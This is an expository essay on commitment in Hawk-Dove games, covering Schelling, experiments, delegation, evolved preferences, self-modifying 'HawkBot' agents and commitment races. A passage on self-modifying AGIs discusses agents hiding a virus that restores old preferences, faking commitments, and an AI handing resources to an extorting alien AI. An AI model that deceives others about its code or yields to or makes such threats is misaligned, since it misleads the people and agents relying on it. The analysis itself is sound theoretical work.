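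| Chance of a wrong signal | Tough moves in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With 10% noise, most people made the soft move at first, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but they made it less often with experience. With 1% noise, nearly everyone ended up making the tough move. Huck and Müller thought boredom caused the decline in the version without noise.

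When the signal was perfect, second movers gave the best response to a tough move 69 times out of 77, or about 90% of the time. The other eight times, they chose a reply that cost both players money. A 90% rate would be more than enough to make committing to Hawk worthwhile in the running example, though people might resist more in a game where giving way leaves them with nothing.

The other player might also decide not to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first move destroys the value of commitment, just as noise does. If you are already sure what someone has done, you have no reason to pay to find out, and if you don't look, they can't influence you. The advantage returns if players are only approximately rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that, in a class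 of contests, it can also survive when the second mover chooses how precisely to observe.

### Changing what you want

A player can also make yielding unattractive without removing the option. Suppose you alone get a bonus of b points whenever you play Hawk. Hawk against Hawk is now worth b − 4 to you, and Dove against Hawk is still worth 0. If b is above 4, Hawk is your better move whatever the other player does. If the other player knows this, they will play Dove. Not counting the bonus, you then get 4 points, the same as from throwing out the steering wheel.

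A fine for playing Dove works the same way. The house buyer's forfeit is an example, and it had to be at least $4,000, the gap between his offer and the most he was willing to pay. Schelling also mentions that England once treated paying off pirates on its coast as a serious crime. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who will be punished for paying, although punishing the victims looks cruel.

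A bonus too small to make the other player back down can be worse than none. With b = 3, a crash is worth −1 to you, so you would still yield if you were sure the other player would play Hawk. In the mixed equilibrium, the other player's probability of playing Hawk must rise from 1/3 to 5/6 to keep you indifferent between Hawk and Dove, while you still play Hawk a third of the time. Your average payoff, not counting the bonus, falls from 4/3 to −2/3.

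### Sending someone else

*Strategic delegation* means handing the decision to someone with different instructions or incentives. In Schelling's house example, the buyer could be an agent for a company whose board has authorised $16,000 and won't meet again for months. The agent can truthfully say he has no power to offer more.

Agents can also have their own reasons to stand firm. A driver who threatens to sue over a single accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company is more believable because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also mentions giving sadists the authority to punish, because they will want to carry out the threat.

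People may also weaken their own authority. Before wage talks, union officials may stir up their members until the members would reject anything under $2 an hour. The officials then can't settle for $1.60 even if they want to, and the employer can see this.

The other player must know about the agent's instructions and expect them to last. Suppose you pay an agent to play Hawk, and the other player has clearly committed to Hawk as well. Cancelling the contract would leave you 4 points better off, and you could offer the agent some of those points to agree. If the other player expects you to cancel, they have no reason to yield.

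### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can commit people to an action, as a contract can. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so if he cared only about money, he would let the theft go. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without losing the $300.

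Anger works like the private bonus for playing Hawk in that it has to be strong enough and other people have to know about it. Frank pointed to hard-to-control signs of emotion, such as blushing and certain facial expressions. These signs don't have to be perfectly reliable, but in the running example, angry people would still need their opponents to back down often enough to make up for the crashes.

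Nobody chooses to have a temper the way a buyer chooses to make a bet, so we need a different explanation for how such preferences arise. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed one in 1992, now known as the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In their model, preferences determine what individuals do, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. An individual can enjoy fighting even when fighting leaves it with fewer offspring.

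In a population of ordinary players, everyone averages 4/3. A few "Hawk-lovers" then appear, who like fighting so much that they always play Hawk, and everyone can see who they are. Ordinary players yield to them, so Hawk-lovers average nearly 4 while they are rare, and their share of the population grows. When that share is x, Hawk-lovers average 4 − 8x and ordinary players average (4/3)(1 − x). The two are equal at x = 0.4, where everyone averages 0.8, less than the 4/3 that players averaged before the Hawk-lovers appeared.

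If players can't see each other's preferences, a rare Hawk-lover averages 4/3 like everyone else, because opponents can't single it out and yield to it. As Hawk-lovers become more common, ordinary players play Dove more often, so the overall share of Hawk moves stays at 1/3 until Hawk-lovers exceed a third of the population.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which allows any preference to arise. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. When they are visible, a stable outcome must give the highest payoff that players can get by all using the same strategy. In the running example, that payoff is 2 each, which players get when everyone plays Dove.

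The population with 40% Hawk-lovers is therefore not stable if every preference is possible. Players of a new type could act like ordinary players towards everyone else but share with their own kind. They would do as well as ordinary players against the others and better against each other. Visible preferences can favour aggression at first, but they also let individuals recognise others who will share.

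### Software that can rewrite itself

*Self-modification* means changing one's own decision rule or preferences before play, and here it is a way to commit. A program that can edit its own code might be able to make itself value fighting 5 points more than before, which a person can't do just by deciding to.

The simplest way to commit to Hawk is to become *HawkBot*, an agent that plays Hawk against every opponent. HawkBot gets a payoff of 4 against an opponent that sees what it is and best-responds. An agent that gets a bonus of 5 for playing Hawk behaves the same way in the running example, but it still compares payoffs. If the cost of a lost fight rose to 400, this agent would yield to an opponent certain to play Hawk, while HawkBot would still fight.

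*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose broad abilities match or exceed a human's, would change its own *utility function*. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro suggested that an agent might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and show this to an opponent, who might then decide not to attack.

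Miller and colleagues argue that changing its preferences can bring an agent better results, even by the standard of its old ones, because other agents may respond to the preferences themselves. Otherwise, the agent could get the same results by keeping its old preferences and acting in the new way. In Hawk-Dove, an unmodified agent can play Hawk just as HawkBot does, but its opponent has no reason to expect it.

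Three conditions probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function: it expects the change to make it better off by its current utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have little reason to change. For example, suppose two agents are negotiating over $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to get less than 80% can probably get $80, unless it meets another agent like itself.

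Such changes may be easier to check in software agents than in human negotiators, who have no comparable way to prove how stubborn they are. An agent could show its code to the other player, or rewrite the code to make its preferences easier to read. To keep the rest private, both agents could submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions.

The change may also last longer than a resolution would. An agent with a bonus of 5 for playing Hawk now values a crash at 1 and yielding at 0, so it doesn't want to change back when it meets a determined Hawk. But its new preferences might lead it to make further changes that would be terrible by its original preferences. Miller and colleagues consider a safeguard that would allow further changes only if they were also improvements by the original preferences.

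In Hawk-Dove, this safeguard would not weaken the commitment, because it can only block changes and the agent with the bonus already has no wish to change back. A provision that made changing back easier could weaken it. The original payoffs favour yielding to an opponent that is certain to play Hawk, so an opponent that knew about the provision could stand firm and wait for the agent to use it. Miller and colleagues warn that other agents will trust a change less if it is easy to erase.

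Secret ways to change back are harder to rule out. An agent could hide a virus near its code that later restores its old preferences, even though the agent would no longer want them back. Inspecting the visible code might not reveal the virus. Other agents would also need to know that the code they were shown is the code that will run, and that no other program can overrule it.

Opponents have good reason to suspect that a HawkBot is fake, because a convincing fake does better than a real one. If the opponent yields, both get 4. If the opponent plays Hawk, the fake can still yield and get 0, while the real one gets −4. Miller and colleagues point out that other agents should expect such deception and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

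A good reputation is also worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself. People often keep promises because breaking one would make others trust them less. An agent that breaks a promise could regain that trust by publicly modifying itself, so it has less to lose. An opponent then can't predict as much from the agent's past behaviour and has to rely more on inspecting its code.

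## Where does the reasoning break down when both players can rewrite themselves?

So far only one player could commit, and the other could only respond. If both players can rewrite themselves, each has the same reason to become HawkBot, and the argument for doing so becomes circular.

### The argument, level by level

At level zero, you respond to the opponent's move, answering Dove with Hawk and Hawk with Dove.

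At level one, you ask how the opponent would respond if you rewrote yourself. If it would play Dove against HawkBot, a program that always plays Hawk, you rewrite yourself as HawkBot and get 4. If it is already HawkBot, you play Dove and get 0.

At level two, you notice that the opponent can do the same to you. If you would play Dove against HawkBot, the opponent will become HawkBot and leave you with nothing, so Dove is the wrong reply to HawkBot. But an agent that plays Hawk even against HawkBot seems to be a HawkBot itself, and two HawkBots get −4 each. The reasoning therefore rules out both Dove and Hawk as replies to HawkBot.

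The argument is easier to check with its premises written out:

1. The opponent predicts your *policy*, a rule that gives a move for each kind of opponent. In particular, it predicts what you would do against HawkBot.
2. The opponent chooses its own form after making this prediction.
3. HawkBots exist because of such predictions. An opponent that expects you to yield becomes HawkBot, which gets it 4 and you 0. An opponent that expects you to refuse does not, because it would get −4.
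4. If you refuse to yield to HawkBot, you are a HawkBot. An opponent that reasons as you do is one too, so you crash and get −4 each.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the case against yielding, and each is true only in some situations. Premise 4 is the case against refusing, and it is false.

### Can the opponent predict your policy?

The opponent has to predict what you would do in a situation that may never arise. It might read your code, run a copy of you, or look at how you treated earlier HawkBots.

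A rough guess that you will yield can be enough to tempt your opponent to commit to Hawk, because committing is worthwhile whenever you are more than two thirds likely to yield.

But being willing to refuse protects you only if the opponent's guess about you depends on your policy. An opponent that knows nothing about you except that most agents yield will make the same guess whatever your policy is.

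Prediction gets harder when both players attempt it. If each predicts by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither finishes. At least one player has to use another method or guess. A player can also make itself hard to predict, for instance by drawing a random number at the last moment to decide how it responds to HawkBot. The opponent can then predict only the odds, and the player has the option of refusing to yield some of the time.

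### Who chooses last?

*Open-minded updatelessness*, a post about agents that commit before they have thought of everything, contains a simple version of premises 1 and 2. Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. But the predictor already knows how she would respond to each move, and it chooses whichever move gets it the most. With the payoffs of the running example, her four possible policies lead to these results:

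| Alice's response to Dove | Alice's response to Hawk | Predictor's move | Alice gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | Hawk | 0 | 4 |
| Dove | Dove | Hawk | 0 | 4 |
| Dove | Hawk | Dove | 2 | 2 |
| Hawk | Hawk | Dove | 4 | 0 |

The policy in the top row gives the best response to every move, but Alice gets nothing from it. If she would instead respond to Hawk with Hawk, the predictor plays Dove, so she never has to carry out that response.

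The predictor acts before Alice does, but Alice has the advantage of commitment because her policy is settled before the predictor chooses. You have the same advantage over an opponent that fits premises 1 and 2, provided that your policy really is settled.

The players can't both have this advantage. If each waits to see the other's final policy before choosing its own, neither ever chooses. If they rewrite themselves at the same moment, each is responding to a forecast of the other's policy that may be wrong.

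### Where do HawkBots come from?

If HawkBots appear only where they expect opponents to yield, you can avoid them by being known not to yield. The forum post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a general argument of this kind by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock would, since behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources.

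Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100. Someone could threaten to press Nuke unless you cooperate, while planning to defect if you do. Threatening a rock that always defects would be pointless because the rock can't give in. So the only reason to threaten you is that you might give in, and you would be better off if you couldn't give in to threats. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who are willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

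In reply, the post describes a threatener who would nuke the rock anyway, to show his other victims that turning into a rock won't save them. The game is now Hawk-Dove, with cooperating as the Dove move, and the threatener calls himself "a rock that always plays Hawk."

Your policy makes little difference to a HawkBot like this. In the running example, suppose it meets thousands of opponents and 90% of them yield. It averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2 points, and one more refusal to yield barely changes that average. If you refuse, you get the full −4, while most of the benefit goes to its future opponents.

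Other HawkBots may not have predicted anything. They might play Hawk because of a programming error, or because they committed to it before they knew you existed. *Open-minded updatelessness* includes a "crazy" predictor that plays Hawk whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice might meet either type, her best policy depends on how likely the crazy one is.

Premise 3 is therefore true of some HawkBots and false of others. Refusing can deter an opponent that chose its program based on how it expected you to respond, but not one that would have played Hawk anyway.

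### Refusing does not make you a HawkBot

Knowing what you do against HawkBot isn't enough to tell whether you are one, because you might treat other opponents differently.

Two other policies respond to HawkBot in opposite ways. *Yielder* always makes the best response to the opponent's move, so it plays Dove against HawkBot and Hawk against any opponent that will play Dove. *Refuser* plays Hawk against HawkBot and Dove against opponents that share.

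This doesn't specify what Refuser does against Yielder. Yielder doesn't share, because it takes the whole prize from anyone who plays Dove, so we can assume that Refuser plays Hawk against it. Suppose for now that all the players recognise each other's policies correctly. Each cell below gives the payoff to the policy on the left, and the last column is for an opponent that shares with everyone by always playing Dove.

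| | Against HawkBot | Against Yielder | Against Refuser | Against an opponent that always shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HawkBot** | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| **Yielder** | 0 | 4, 0 or 4/3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Refuser** | −4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Two Yielders play the original game, which has three equilibria, so their payoffs depend on which equilibrium they reach, if they reach one.

HawkBot and Refuser behave the same way against HawkBot and against Yielder. But two HawkBots crash, while two Refusers share the prize and get 2 each. So premise 4 is false, which removes the reason for thinking that two players who both refuse to yield must crash.

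Refuser resembles Retaliator, a strategy in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation. But Refuser has only one move, so it can't wait for an attack and has to know beforehand what kind of opponent it is facing.

The table also shows which policy is best for an opponent that has correctly predicted yours. If you are Refuser, the opponent gets −4 as HawkBot, 0 as Yielder, and 2 as another Refuser or as an agent that always shares, so it will share and you get 2. If you are Yielder, the opponent can get 4 as HawkBot or Refuser, and you get 0.

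If the opponent knows that you are HawkBot and can still adapt, the most it can get is 0, and you get 4. So Refuser isn't the highest-scoring policy against an opponent that always adapts. But HawkBot crashes against opponents that have already settled on refusing, while Refuser can share with them.

### Telling Refusers from HawkBots

The table assumes that players recognise each other correctly, which is difficult when two Refusers meet. A Refuser plays Dove only against opponents that share, so whether each one shares depends on whether the other does. Both can play Dove consistently with this rule, but they can also both play Hawk, each treating the other as an opponent that doesn't share. To get 2 each, they must recognise each other as Refusers, perhaps from their code, and play Dove without waiting for the other to go first.

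Mistakes can be cheap or expensive, depending on how the other Refuser reacts. Suppose each mistakes the other for HawkBot with probability m, independently. If a Refuser that has been mistaken for HawkBot still plays Dove, it loses the prize but there is no crash. They crash only if both make the mistake, so each averages

2 − 6m².

If m is 10%, this is 1.94, almost as good as perfect recognition. But suppose each can also see which move the other is about to make. A Refuser facing an opponent that is about to play Hawk might decide that this is a HawkBot and play Hawk as well. A single mistake now leads to a crash. With m at 10%, at least one of them makes a mistake 19% of the time, and each averages

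2 − 6 × 0.19 = 0.86,

which is less than the 4/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

Refuser also has to decide which agents to treat as HawkBots. An agent that plays Hawk against everyone except its own copies doesn't fit the definition, but it is just as bad for Refuser, so Refuser has to consider how each agent would play against it in particular. An agent could also pass itself off as another Refuser and then play Hawk, which would get it a payoff of 4.

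Refuser could be more lenient and refuse only those HawkBots that chose their form because they expected Refuser to yield. It would then yield to any HawkBot that nothing could have deterred, and get 0 instead of −4. But every HawkBot would then want to pass for one that nothing could have deterred.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Alice has a similar problem even though nobody lies to her. Suppose it has never occurred to her that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to play Hawk whatever happens, so she is sure the predictor will play Dove. Then the predictor plays Hawk, and she thinks of the crazy type for the first time. If she decides that she should have considered it likely from the start, she drops her plan and plays Dove. An ordinary predictor that foresees this will also play Hawk, because that will give her the idea and lead her to play Dove.

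Alice could avoid this by refusing to reconsider, but then she would crash into any predictor that really was crazy. In the post's view, she should still reconsider, even though an ordinary predictor will sometimes exploit that.

### Which opponent are you comparing against?

Dove is the best response to HawkBot. Even with perfect recognition, Refuser gets −4 against a real HawkBot and Yielder would get 0, but this difference alone does not show that refusing is a mistake.

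But a best response is the best move against a fixed opponent. To find the best response to HawkBot, you keep HawkBot in place and compare 0 for Dove with −4 for Hawk. If premises 1 to 3 are true, changing your policy also changes which opponent you meet. As Yielder, you meet a HawkBot and get 0, while as Refuser, you meet an opponent that shares and get 2. So the right comparison when you choose a policy is between 0 and 2, not 0 and −4.

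The level-two argument mixes the two comparisons. Its case against yielding assumes that the opponent's form depends on your policy, but its case against refusing assumes that the opponent is a HawkBot regardless, even though by premise 3 it would not have become one if it expected you to refuse. The contradiction disappears if we use either comparison throughout. You should yield if the opponent is already a HawkBot, and you should be an agent that refuses if the opponent adapts to your policy.

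If your opponent can predict you, you can overcorrect by always acting as though you were moving first and the opponent were adapting to you. In Hawk-Dove this means playing Hawk, and if both players do it, they crash.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought this rule followed from assuming that rational players can predict each other. He considered the rule ridiculous, so he rejected the assumption. Allan Gibbard replied that the rule doesn't follow from it. When you start to think about the game, you may be confident that one correct theory settles it, and that your opponent will discover this theory and expect you to follow it. But you haven't yet worked out what it recommends.

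On this account, the opponent expects you to do whatever the right theory recommends, but this doesn't let you change that expectation by choosing Hawk. The right theory also couldn't tell both players in Hawk-Dove to act as if they were moving first, because each would then expect the other to play Hawk and would do better by playing Dove.

Whether your policy influences the opponent therefore depends on how the opponent predicts what you will do. If it has read your code and is choosing how to rewrite itself in response, a different policy would have led it to choose differently. If it has only worked out what any rational player would do, deciding to be tougher than that won't affect its choice, because it can't know about your decision.

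### The case for yielding

Suppose a HawkBot is already there, and you know that it won't change. You can get 0 or −4. Why would you choose −4?

Refusers may do better on average because fewer HawkBots challenge them. But once a HawkBot has challenged you, refusing will not give you the payoff of someone who was never challenged. So it may be good to be a Refuser even if refusing is not rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, defends the general point that an act can be rational even though people disposed to act otherwise end up richer.

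The same is true of Jones's temper in Frank's example. It may keep thieves away, but if someone steals the briefcase anyway, going to court still costs Jones more than the briefcase is worth.

A supporter of refusing can accept this arithmetic and reply that you can't have the benefits of being a Refuser if you recalculate when a HawkBot appears. An agent that plans to refuse, but then yields because 0 is more than −4, is a Yielder, and an opponent that can read its code will know this and become HawkBot. Schwarz's point is about which act is rational once the agent faces a HawkBot, while the reply is about which policy to have before the opponent chooses.

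Some of this disagreement disappears if you can commit early enough. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers agents that follow causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Such an agent would yield to a HawkBot that is already there, but it can commit in advance to the policy that looks best beforehand, even one with results it will later regret. A commenter asked whether this counts in favour of the rival theories, since the agent would be binding itself to act as they recommend.

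In Hawk-Dove, a player has to commit to Hawk before the opponent makes its prediction. Someone who first considers the problem when already facing a HawkBot is too late, and committing would only lower their payoff from 0 to −4.

### Other meanings of "naive decision theory"

Other writers use the phrase "naive decision theory" for quite different things.

*Naive Decision Theory*, a forum post by a user called snarles, proposes an AI whose only decision is how to rewrite its own code. For each program up to a certain length, the AI predicts how much it would value the state of the universe at some distant time, such as 10 billion years from now, if it became that program. It then becomes the program with the highest predicted value, which may rewrite itself again later. The post assumes that nobody else in the universe can self-modify.

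This AI chooses a whole policy at once instead of responding to one move at a time, but it still treats other agents as fixed when it chooses. In the replies, one commenter imagines an alien AI, built a million years ago, that predicted humans would build an AI of this kind. The alien AI committed itself to a mutually destructive war unless it received 99% of our resources. When our AI starts up, it works out that the alien AI exists and immediately hands over the resources. The alien AI made its commitment only because it expected this response.

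This is the Yielder's problem on a larger scale. snarles replied that we probably have a million years or more before we meet anyone else, so the AI could grow first and work out a better decision theory later. The commenter answered that an AI built to assume there are no other players would not believe in them even when it saw them, and would carry on as before. Another commenter thought the assumption was unnecessary, since the AI could allow for other self-modifying agents in its predictions. But it would then need to predict agents that are also predicting it, and the proposal includes no method for doing this.

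#### A program that misleads itself

The phrase is also the name of a program for an imagined tournament in which every program can read its opponent's code and the rules of each game. The program works like this:

1. For each move it could make, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if I make this move, my payoff is such-and-such".
2. If it finds a proof for every move, it makes the one with the highest payoff.
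3. If it can't find a proof for some move, it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy.

This looks safe, but it can go wrong even without an opponent. Suppose the program can choose a, which pays $1, or b, which pays $10. It ought to prove "if I choose a, I get $1" and "if I choose b, I get $10", and then choose b. But it might prove these statements instead:

- "I choose a."
- "If I choose a, I get $1."
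- "If I choose b, I get $0."

It then chooses a, because $1 is more than $0.

The last statement is true, though it sounds false, because in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Here P is "I choose b", which is false because the program chooses a. The statement is called a *spurious counterfactual* because it is true only for this reason, and it gives no information about the payoff the program would get from choosing b.

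The reasoning is circular but consistent. If the program finds these proofs, it chooses a, which makes them correct. A spurious counterfactual can only be about a move the program doesn't make, so the program never makes the move that would expose the error.

The obvious repairs don't work. Forbidding the program to prove statements about its own choice fails because it might prove an innocent-looking statement about numbers that encodes the same thing, and no program can recognise every such encoding. The program also can't be relied on to find the sensible proofs first just because they are simpler. One can build a valid proof-searcher that finds a spurious proof first, or a game that leads a good proof-searcher to do so.

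A more promising fix is to have the program prove how its opponent will respond to each move, then look up the payoffs in the matrix. This seems to prevent an opponent from exploiting the program in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But the program now depends on the matrix it is given being correct, and spurious proofs could still lead it to defect against an exact copy of itself.

In Hawk-Dove, a program that is going to play Dove could prove "if I play Hawk, I get −4" even against an opponent that would have yielded. Anyone who saw the program's code before the tournament might design an opponent that leads it to this proof. As at level two, the program yields to avoid a crash that would not have happened. But the level-two mistake comes from treating the opponent as fixed, while this one comes from relying on an "if" statement that is true only because the program doesn't play Hawk, which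 is no help in choosing between moves.

#### Naive choice over time

Philosophers and economists who study *dynamic choice* (choices made at several points in time) use "naive" in another sense. They call a chooser naive if it picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will still want to follow that plan later.

Suppose a naive chooser expects to meet opponents that can predict it. Its best plan seems to be to play Hawk against any HawkBot, since this should deter opponents from becoming HawkBots. The chooser adopts this plan and expects to share the prize. But when it meets a HawkBot, yielding looks better than fighting, so it yields. The opponent was never deterred because it had predicted that the chooser would abandon its plan.

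A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and makes only plans it will carry out. It predicts that it would yield to a HawkBot, so it doesn't rely on a plan to refuse, and may rewrite its code instead if it can do so in time. A *resolute* chooser makes the same plan as the naive chooser and keeps to it, even when yielding would earn it 4 more points.

Without a binding commitment, naive and sophisticated choosers both yield when they meet a HawkBot, although only the sophisticated chooser predicted that it would. A resolute chooser with this plan acts as Refuser does. It can keep to the plan without rewriting itself, but it still has to convince the opponent that it is resolute.

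## What are the equilibria when self-commitment is itself a move?

Whether to become HawkBot is a decision, so we can add it to the game as a move. Each player then chooses between committing and waiting, and we can work out the equilibria of the larger game.

Suppose the game has one stage before the contest. Each player either becomes HawkBot or waits, and only afterward do they see each other's choice. A player who waited yields if the other became HawkBot. If both waited, they play the original game, and we assume they play its mixed equilibrium, which is worth 4/3 to each.

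| | Other becomes HawkBot | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You become HawkBot** | −4, −4 | 4, 0 |
| **You wait** | 0, 4 | 4/3, 4/3 |

The payoffs rank in the same order as before: 4 for committing alone, 4/3 if neither player commits, 0 for waiting while the other commits, and −4 if both commit. So the commitment stage is also a Hawk-Dove game, with becoming HawkBot as the Hawk move and waiting as the Dove move. The only difference is that two players who wait get 4/3 each instead of 2, because they still have to play the contest.

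Suppose the other player becomes HawkBot with probability c. You average 4 − 8c by committing and (4/3)(1 − c) by waiting. These are the same formulas as for visible Hawk-lovers and the ordinary players who yield to them, so the two payoffs are again equal at c = 0.4. Each player then averages 0.8, down from 4/3 when neither commits.

Both players commit in 16% of games, and these always end in a crash. Both wait in 36% of games, and one in nine of these ends in a crash, which adds 4%. The total crash rate is therefore 20%, up from 11%. As a check, each crash destroys 12 points, so the two players' average payoffs should add up to the prize minus 12 times the crash rate, which is 4 − 12 × 0.2 = 1.6, or 0.8 each.

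So when both players can commit, each ends up about half a point worse off than if neither could.

### Committing before the commitment stage

If it pays to commit before the contest, it should also pay to commit before the other player's first chance to do so. Add another stage at the front, and let v be what each player expects if both wait there. Committing gives 4 − 8c and waiting gives v(1 − c). Setting these equal gives

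c = (4 − v)/(8 − v),

and the new expected payoff is

v′ = v(1 − c) = 4v/(8 − v).

Starting from 4/3, the formula gives 0.8 for one stage, as before. Putting 0.8 back in gives 0.44 for two stages, and so on.

| Commitment stages before the game | Chance that each player commits at the first stage | Expected payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.33 | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.80 | 20% |
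| 2 | 44% | 0.44 | 26% |
| 3 | 47% | 0.24 | 29% |
| 5 | 49% | 0.06 | 32% |
| No limit | 50% | 0 | 33% |

The payoffs are 4/3, 4/5, 4/9, 4/17 and so on. Each denominator is one more than a power of two, so each added stage roughly halves the payoff. Three stages remove more than four fifths of the original value.

With a very large number of stages, each player commits with a probability close to 1/2 at each of the early ones. A quarter of the time both commit and crash, half the time exactly one commits, and a quarter of the time both wait and face the same choice again. Crashes are therefore half as common as single winners, so a third of all games end in a crash. Each player wins, yields or crashes with equal probability, for an average of (4 + 0 − 4)/3 = 0, which is no better than always yielding. A crash leaves the two players with 12 fewer points in total than a game with one winner,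 so crashing in a third of games lowers their combined average by 4 points, which is the whole prize.

Both players would be better off if they ignored the extra stages, but each has a reason not to. A player who was sure the other would wait could get 4 by committing, which is more than v, so neither can count on the other to wait. A player who waits gets v only if the other waits too, so any chance that the other commits makes the new game worth less than the old one. The less the rest of the game is worth, the less a player gives up by committing early, which is why the first column of probabilities rises.

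A deadlier crash slows the decline, but the payoff still approaches 0. If the penalty for losing a fight is 400, the payoff starts at 1.98 and takes 54 commitment stages to fall below 1. As stages are added, the chance of a crash rises from (V/C)², or 1 in 10,000, toward V/C, or 1 in 100.

### Who commits?

The calculation so far uses only the mixed equilibrium. Like any Hawk-Dove game, the commitment stage also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one player commits and the other waits. If you become HawkBot and the other player waits, you get 4 and they get 0. You would get only 4/3 if you waited too, and they would get −4 if they also committed, so neither of you gains by switching. The same is true with the roles reversed, and however many stages there are. Nobody loses anything to crashes in these equilibria, but the players still need to know which of them will commit.

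As Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Renou, and later Bade and colleagues, proved more generally that every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome when players can first make commitments that are free, permanent and certain to work. With HawkBots, the original mixed equilibrium disappears only because the players can't commit to anything except Hawk. If they could commit to probabilities, both could commit to playing Hawk a third of the time, and neither would gain by doing anything else.

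A coin toss helps only if it happens before anyone can commit. Suppose the players have agreed that if both wait, they will toss a coin for the prize. Waiting together is now worth 2 each, so the matrix for the commitment stage is the original Hawk-Dove matrix, and its mixed equilibrium is worth 4/3. Being able to commit before the toss cancels the coin's benefit. To keep that benefit, the players would have to toss the coin first and let it decide who becomes HawkBot.

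An established custom can even hurt the player it favors. Suppose both players know that if neither commits, you will play Hawk and the other player will play Dove. You then have no reason to commit, because you get 4 either way if they wait, and if they commit, you get 0 by waiting and −4 by committing. But if they expect you to wait, they can become HawkBot and take the prize. You could prevent this by committing first, but if you thought there was any chance they were also committing, you would rather wait.

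### Choosing when to move

Losses in the commitment stage come from players who commit without seeing whether the other has done the same. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Economists have studied the timing of commitment separately, mostly for firms that want to move before a competitor.

In 1990, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky compared two arrangements. In one, each firm announces whether it will act early or late before choosing its action. In the other, a firm that wants to act early must choose its action immediately, without knowing whether its competitor is also acting early.

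The difference matters a great deal in Hawk-Dove. Suppose each player announces "early" or "late" before choosing a move. If the times differ, the early player gets 4 and the late one gets 0. If the times are the same, they play the ordinary game and get 4/3 each. "Early" is better whatever the other player announces, so both choose it and get 4/3, the same as in the ordinary game. If an early player must choose Hawk blindly, the game becomes the HawkBot stage again, with its 20% chance of a crash.

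In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens asked which firm would lead in the second arrangement. Their two firms choose how much to produce, and one has lower costs. The low-cost firm leads because committing early is riskier for the high-cost firm. They reached this answer using *risk dominance*, a criterion that, roughly, picks the equilibrium that survives more doubt about what the other player will do.

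We can try the same idea on Hawk-Dove. Suppose losing a fight lowers the other player's payoff by 20 but still lowers yours by 12, so that a crash gives them −8 and you −4. You do better by committing if you think the chance that they will commit is below 40%, while their threshold for your committing is 23%. If each of you initially thinks the other has about a one-in-three chance of committing, you will commit and they will wait.

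In the mixed equilibrium, the player with more to lose commits 40% of the time and you commit 23% of the time. This is backwards, as it was when one player valued the prize more. Risk dominance seems a better guide to what two unequal players would do, although it doesn't predict what two identical players would do.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

HawkBot's commitment is certain to work. Vincent Crawford dropped this assumption in 1982, in an early formal model of Schelling's ideas about bargaining. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands total more than there is to share, each bargainer privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, there is no deal.

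Crawford found that when a large penalty for backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, as Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. This is surprising because one might expect conflict mainly when a large penalty is likely.

In the running example, suppose that an attempt to become HawkBot succeeds with probability q, and that both players can see whether it did. Trying to commit beats waiting if the other player becomes a HawkBot less than 40% of the time. When q is below 0.4, this holds even if the other player is certain to try, so both players should try. This removes the lopsided equilibria and the puzzle about who commits, but it also means that neither player holds back. With q at 0.3, both attempts succeed 9% of the time, which leads to a crash. Crashes that happen after both attempts fail bring the total to 14%, and each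 player's average payoff is 1.13. When q is above 0.4, a player who expects the other to try is better off waiting, so the lopsided equilibria return.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008. In their model, two bargainers can each wait or try, at a small cost, to commit to a demand. If attempts never fail, there are three equilibria, much like those of the HawkBot stage: one player gets everything, the other does, or there is a high chance of conflict. If attempts sometimes fail, the only equilibrium is for both players to try to commit to taking everything. They end in conflict whenever both succeed, which happens 81% of the time if each attempt has a 90% chance of success.

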